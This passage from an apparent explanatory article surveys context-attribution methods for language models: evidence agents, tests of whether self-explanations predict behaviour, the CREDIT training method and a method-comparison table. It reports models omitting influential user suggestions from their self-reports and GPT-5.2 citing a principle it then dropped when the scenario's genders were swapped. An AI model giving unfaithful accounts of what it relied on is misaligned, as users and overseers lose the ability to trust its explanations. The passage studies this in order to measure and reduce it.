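The trained agent was about as persuasive as people were. Its sentences also persuaded judges it had not trained with, which chose the supported option more than 46% of the time, compared with 25% without evidence. A private code between an agent and its judge would not have worked on other judges. Each agent still persuaded its own judge most often, so some of its choices probably exploited that network's quirks.

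A sentence in favour of a wrong option roughly doubled the share of people who chose that option, so finding a persuasive sentence for an option is not evidence that it is correct.

An agent's choice of a sentence doesn't show that the judge used it either. The agents measure what would persuade the judge in isolation, which is a form of sufficiency, but with the full passage the judge might have relied on something else. The claim that the sentences influenced the answer is much stronger if the judge answers from them alone. For this purpose, Perez and colleagues also let the agents compete to fill a shared pool of evidence, and people could answer accurately from about 20% of the passage.

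### Asking the model what it relied on

Language models can explain their answers in words, which takes no access to their internals. The difficulty is telling a report of what happened from a plausible story. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether such explanations help an observer predict the model's behaviour:

1. A model receives a short profile, such as a patient's age and symptoms, and gives a yes-or-no answer with an explanation.
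2. The experimenters find a real profile in the same dataset that differs in at most two features.
3. A second model predicts how the first will answer for the new profile, once without the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers, and the experimenters compare.

If $A_0$ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanations and $A_1$ the accuracy with them, the measure is

$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

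A rise from 80% to 85% would count as 0.25, because it removes a quarter of the errors. For the 18 models in the study, the explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors.

An explanation could help simply because it is sensible, so Mayne and colleagues replaced each one with an explanation by a different model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, a model's own explanations removed 35.9% of the errors and the substitutes removed 31.7%. The gap was smaller for the other four families but always in the same direction. A model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about it that other models' explanations lack, but the substitutes provided around nine tenths of the benefit.

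Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

These tasks involve only a few named features, so the results may not carry over to a passage of 30 sentences. The same design could work on such a passage if the second model had to predict whether deleting a particular sentence would change the answer.

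In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of evidence more directly. They gave models a question and a piece of outside information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage. The models had to end each response with a line naming the information they had relied on, or "none".

To check that line, they removed the information and ran the question four more times. They counted the information as influential if the model had given the suggested answer but gave it at most once in the four reruns. They counted it as not influential if the model had never adopted that answer or still gave it in at least three reruns. They left out cases where the model gave it in exactly two.

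Eleven leading models did poorly at reporting whether a user's suggestion had influenced them. Nine of them acknowledged an influential suggestion in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models with a method called CREDIT. They took each model's own responses, replaced only the final line with what the reruns had shown, and fine-tuned the model on the edited responses. In the table below, an omission is an influential suggestion that the model didn't name, and a false attribution is a suggestion that it named but that had made no difference.

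| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

Two of the four models made more false attributions after training but far fewer omissions, and the average of the two error rates fell for all four. Qwen3-8B stayed at chance when Zhou and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so its improvement with the unshuffled labels did not come just from learning to write the line.

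A model could score fairly well by naming a suggestion whenever its answer agrees with the suggestion. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this rule is useless. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on influential and non-influential suggestions, for which chance is 0.50. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on these answers rose from 0.49 to 0.77. This is a real improvement, but 0.77 is still well below the model's 0.86 on all answers.

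The training didn't always carry over to other kinds of information. After training on user suggestions alone, Qwen3-8B got worse at reporting the influence of tool outputs, with balanced accuracy falling from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information worked better. It also raised balanced accuracy from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84 on a separate benchmark's longer passages, which argue for wrong answers to science questions.

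CREDIT, like AT2, learns to predict the effects of removing text. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models observe their own reasoning. A model could instead learn to recognise questions it can't answer unaided and name the outside information in those cases. An accurate prediction is still useful to a user. But Zhou and colleagues' labels concern whole pieces of information, so training a model to name single sentences would require rerunning it with those sentences removed.

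### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on what the researcher can access, how many answers need explaining, and whether the aim is to check the model or the answer.

| Situation | Method | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answers are visible | Delete text, rerun several times and count changed answers | Several runs per deletion | Misses small changes in confidence |
| Probabilities are visible, short passage | Delete each sentence in turn | One run per sentence | Misses repeated evidence |
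| Probabilities are visible, long text | ContextCite | About 32 runs per answer | Assumes that effects add up |
| Attention is visible, thousands of answers | AT2 | About 64,000 runs once, then less than half a run per answer | Can't tell which option a sentence favours |
| A new model is possible | Select text, then answer from it | Extra training and often some accuracy | Hides the reasons for the selection |
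| A reader wants to check the answer | Evidence agents or Jevidence | Up to one judgement per sentence, or 2% to 7% more time | Makes no claim about influence |
| Users see only the reply | Self-reports trained on reruns | Training, then almost nothing | Wrong in about one case in six |

The choice of method often depends on what access researchers have to the model. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* points out that ContextCite needs the model's probabilities. AT2 also needs its attention weights, which companies rarely provide for their commercial models. Researchers who can see only the model's answers can still use repeated deletion, and they can use an untrained model's own explanation to choose what to delete first.

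For short passages, the faster methods may save no computation. Deleting each sentence of a 30-sentence passage in turn takes 30 runs, about as many as ContextCite, and measures the effects directly. The deletion test proposed earlier for the evidence filter would take about 50,000 runs of BERT-large, fewer than AT2 needs for training alone. Fitted scores become worthwhile for a text of several hundred sentences or a steady stream of new questions, provided that the researcher checks them against held-out deletions from the same kind of text.
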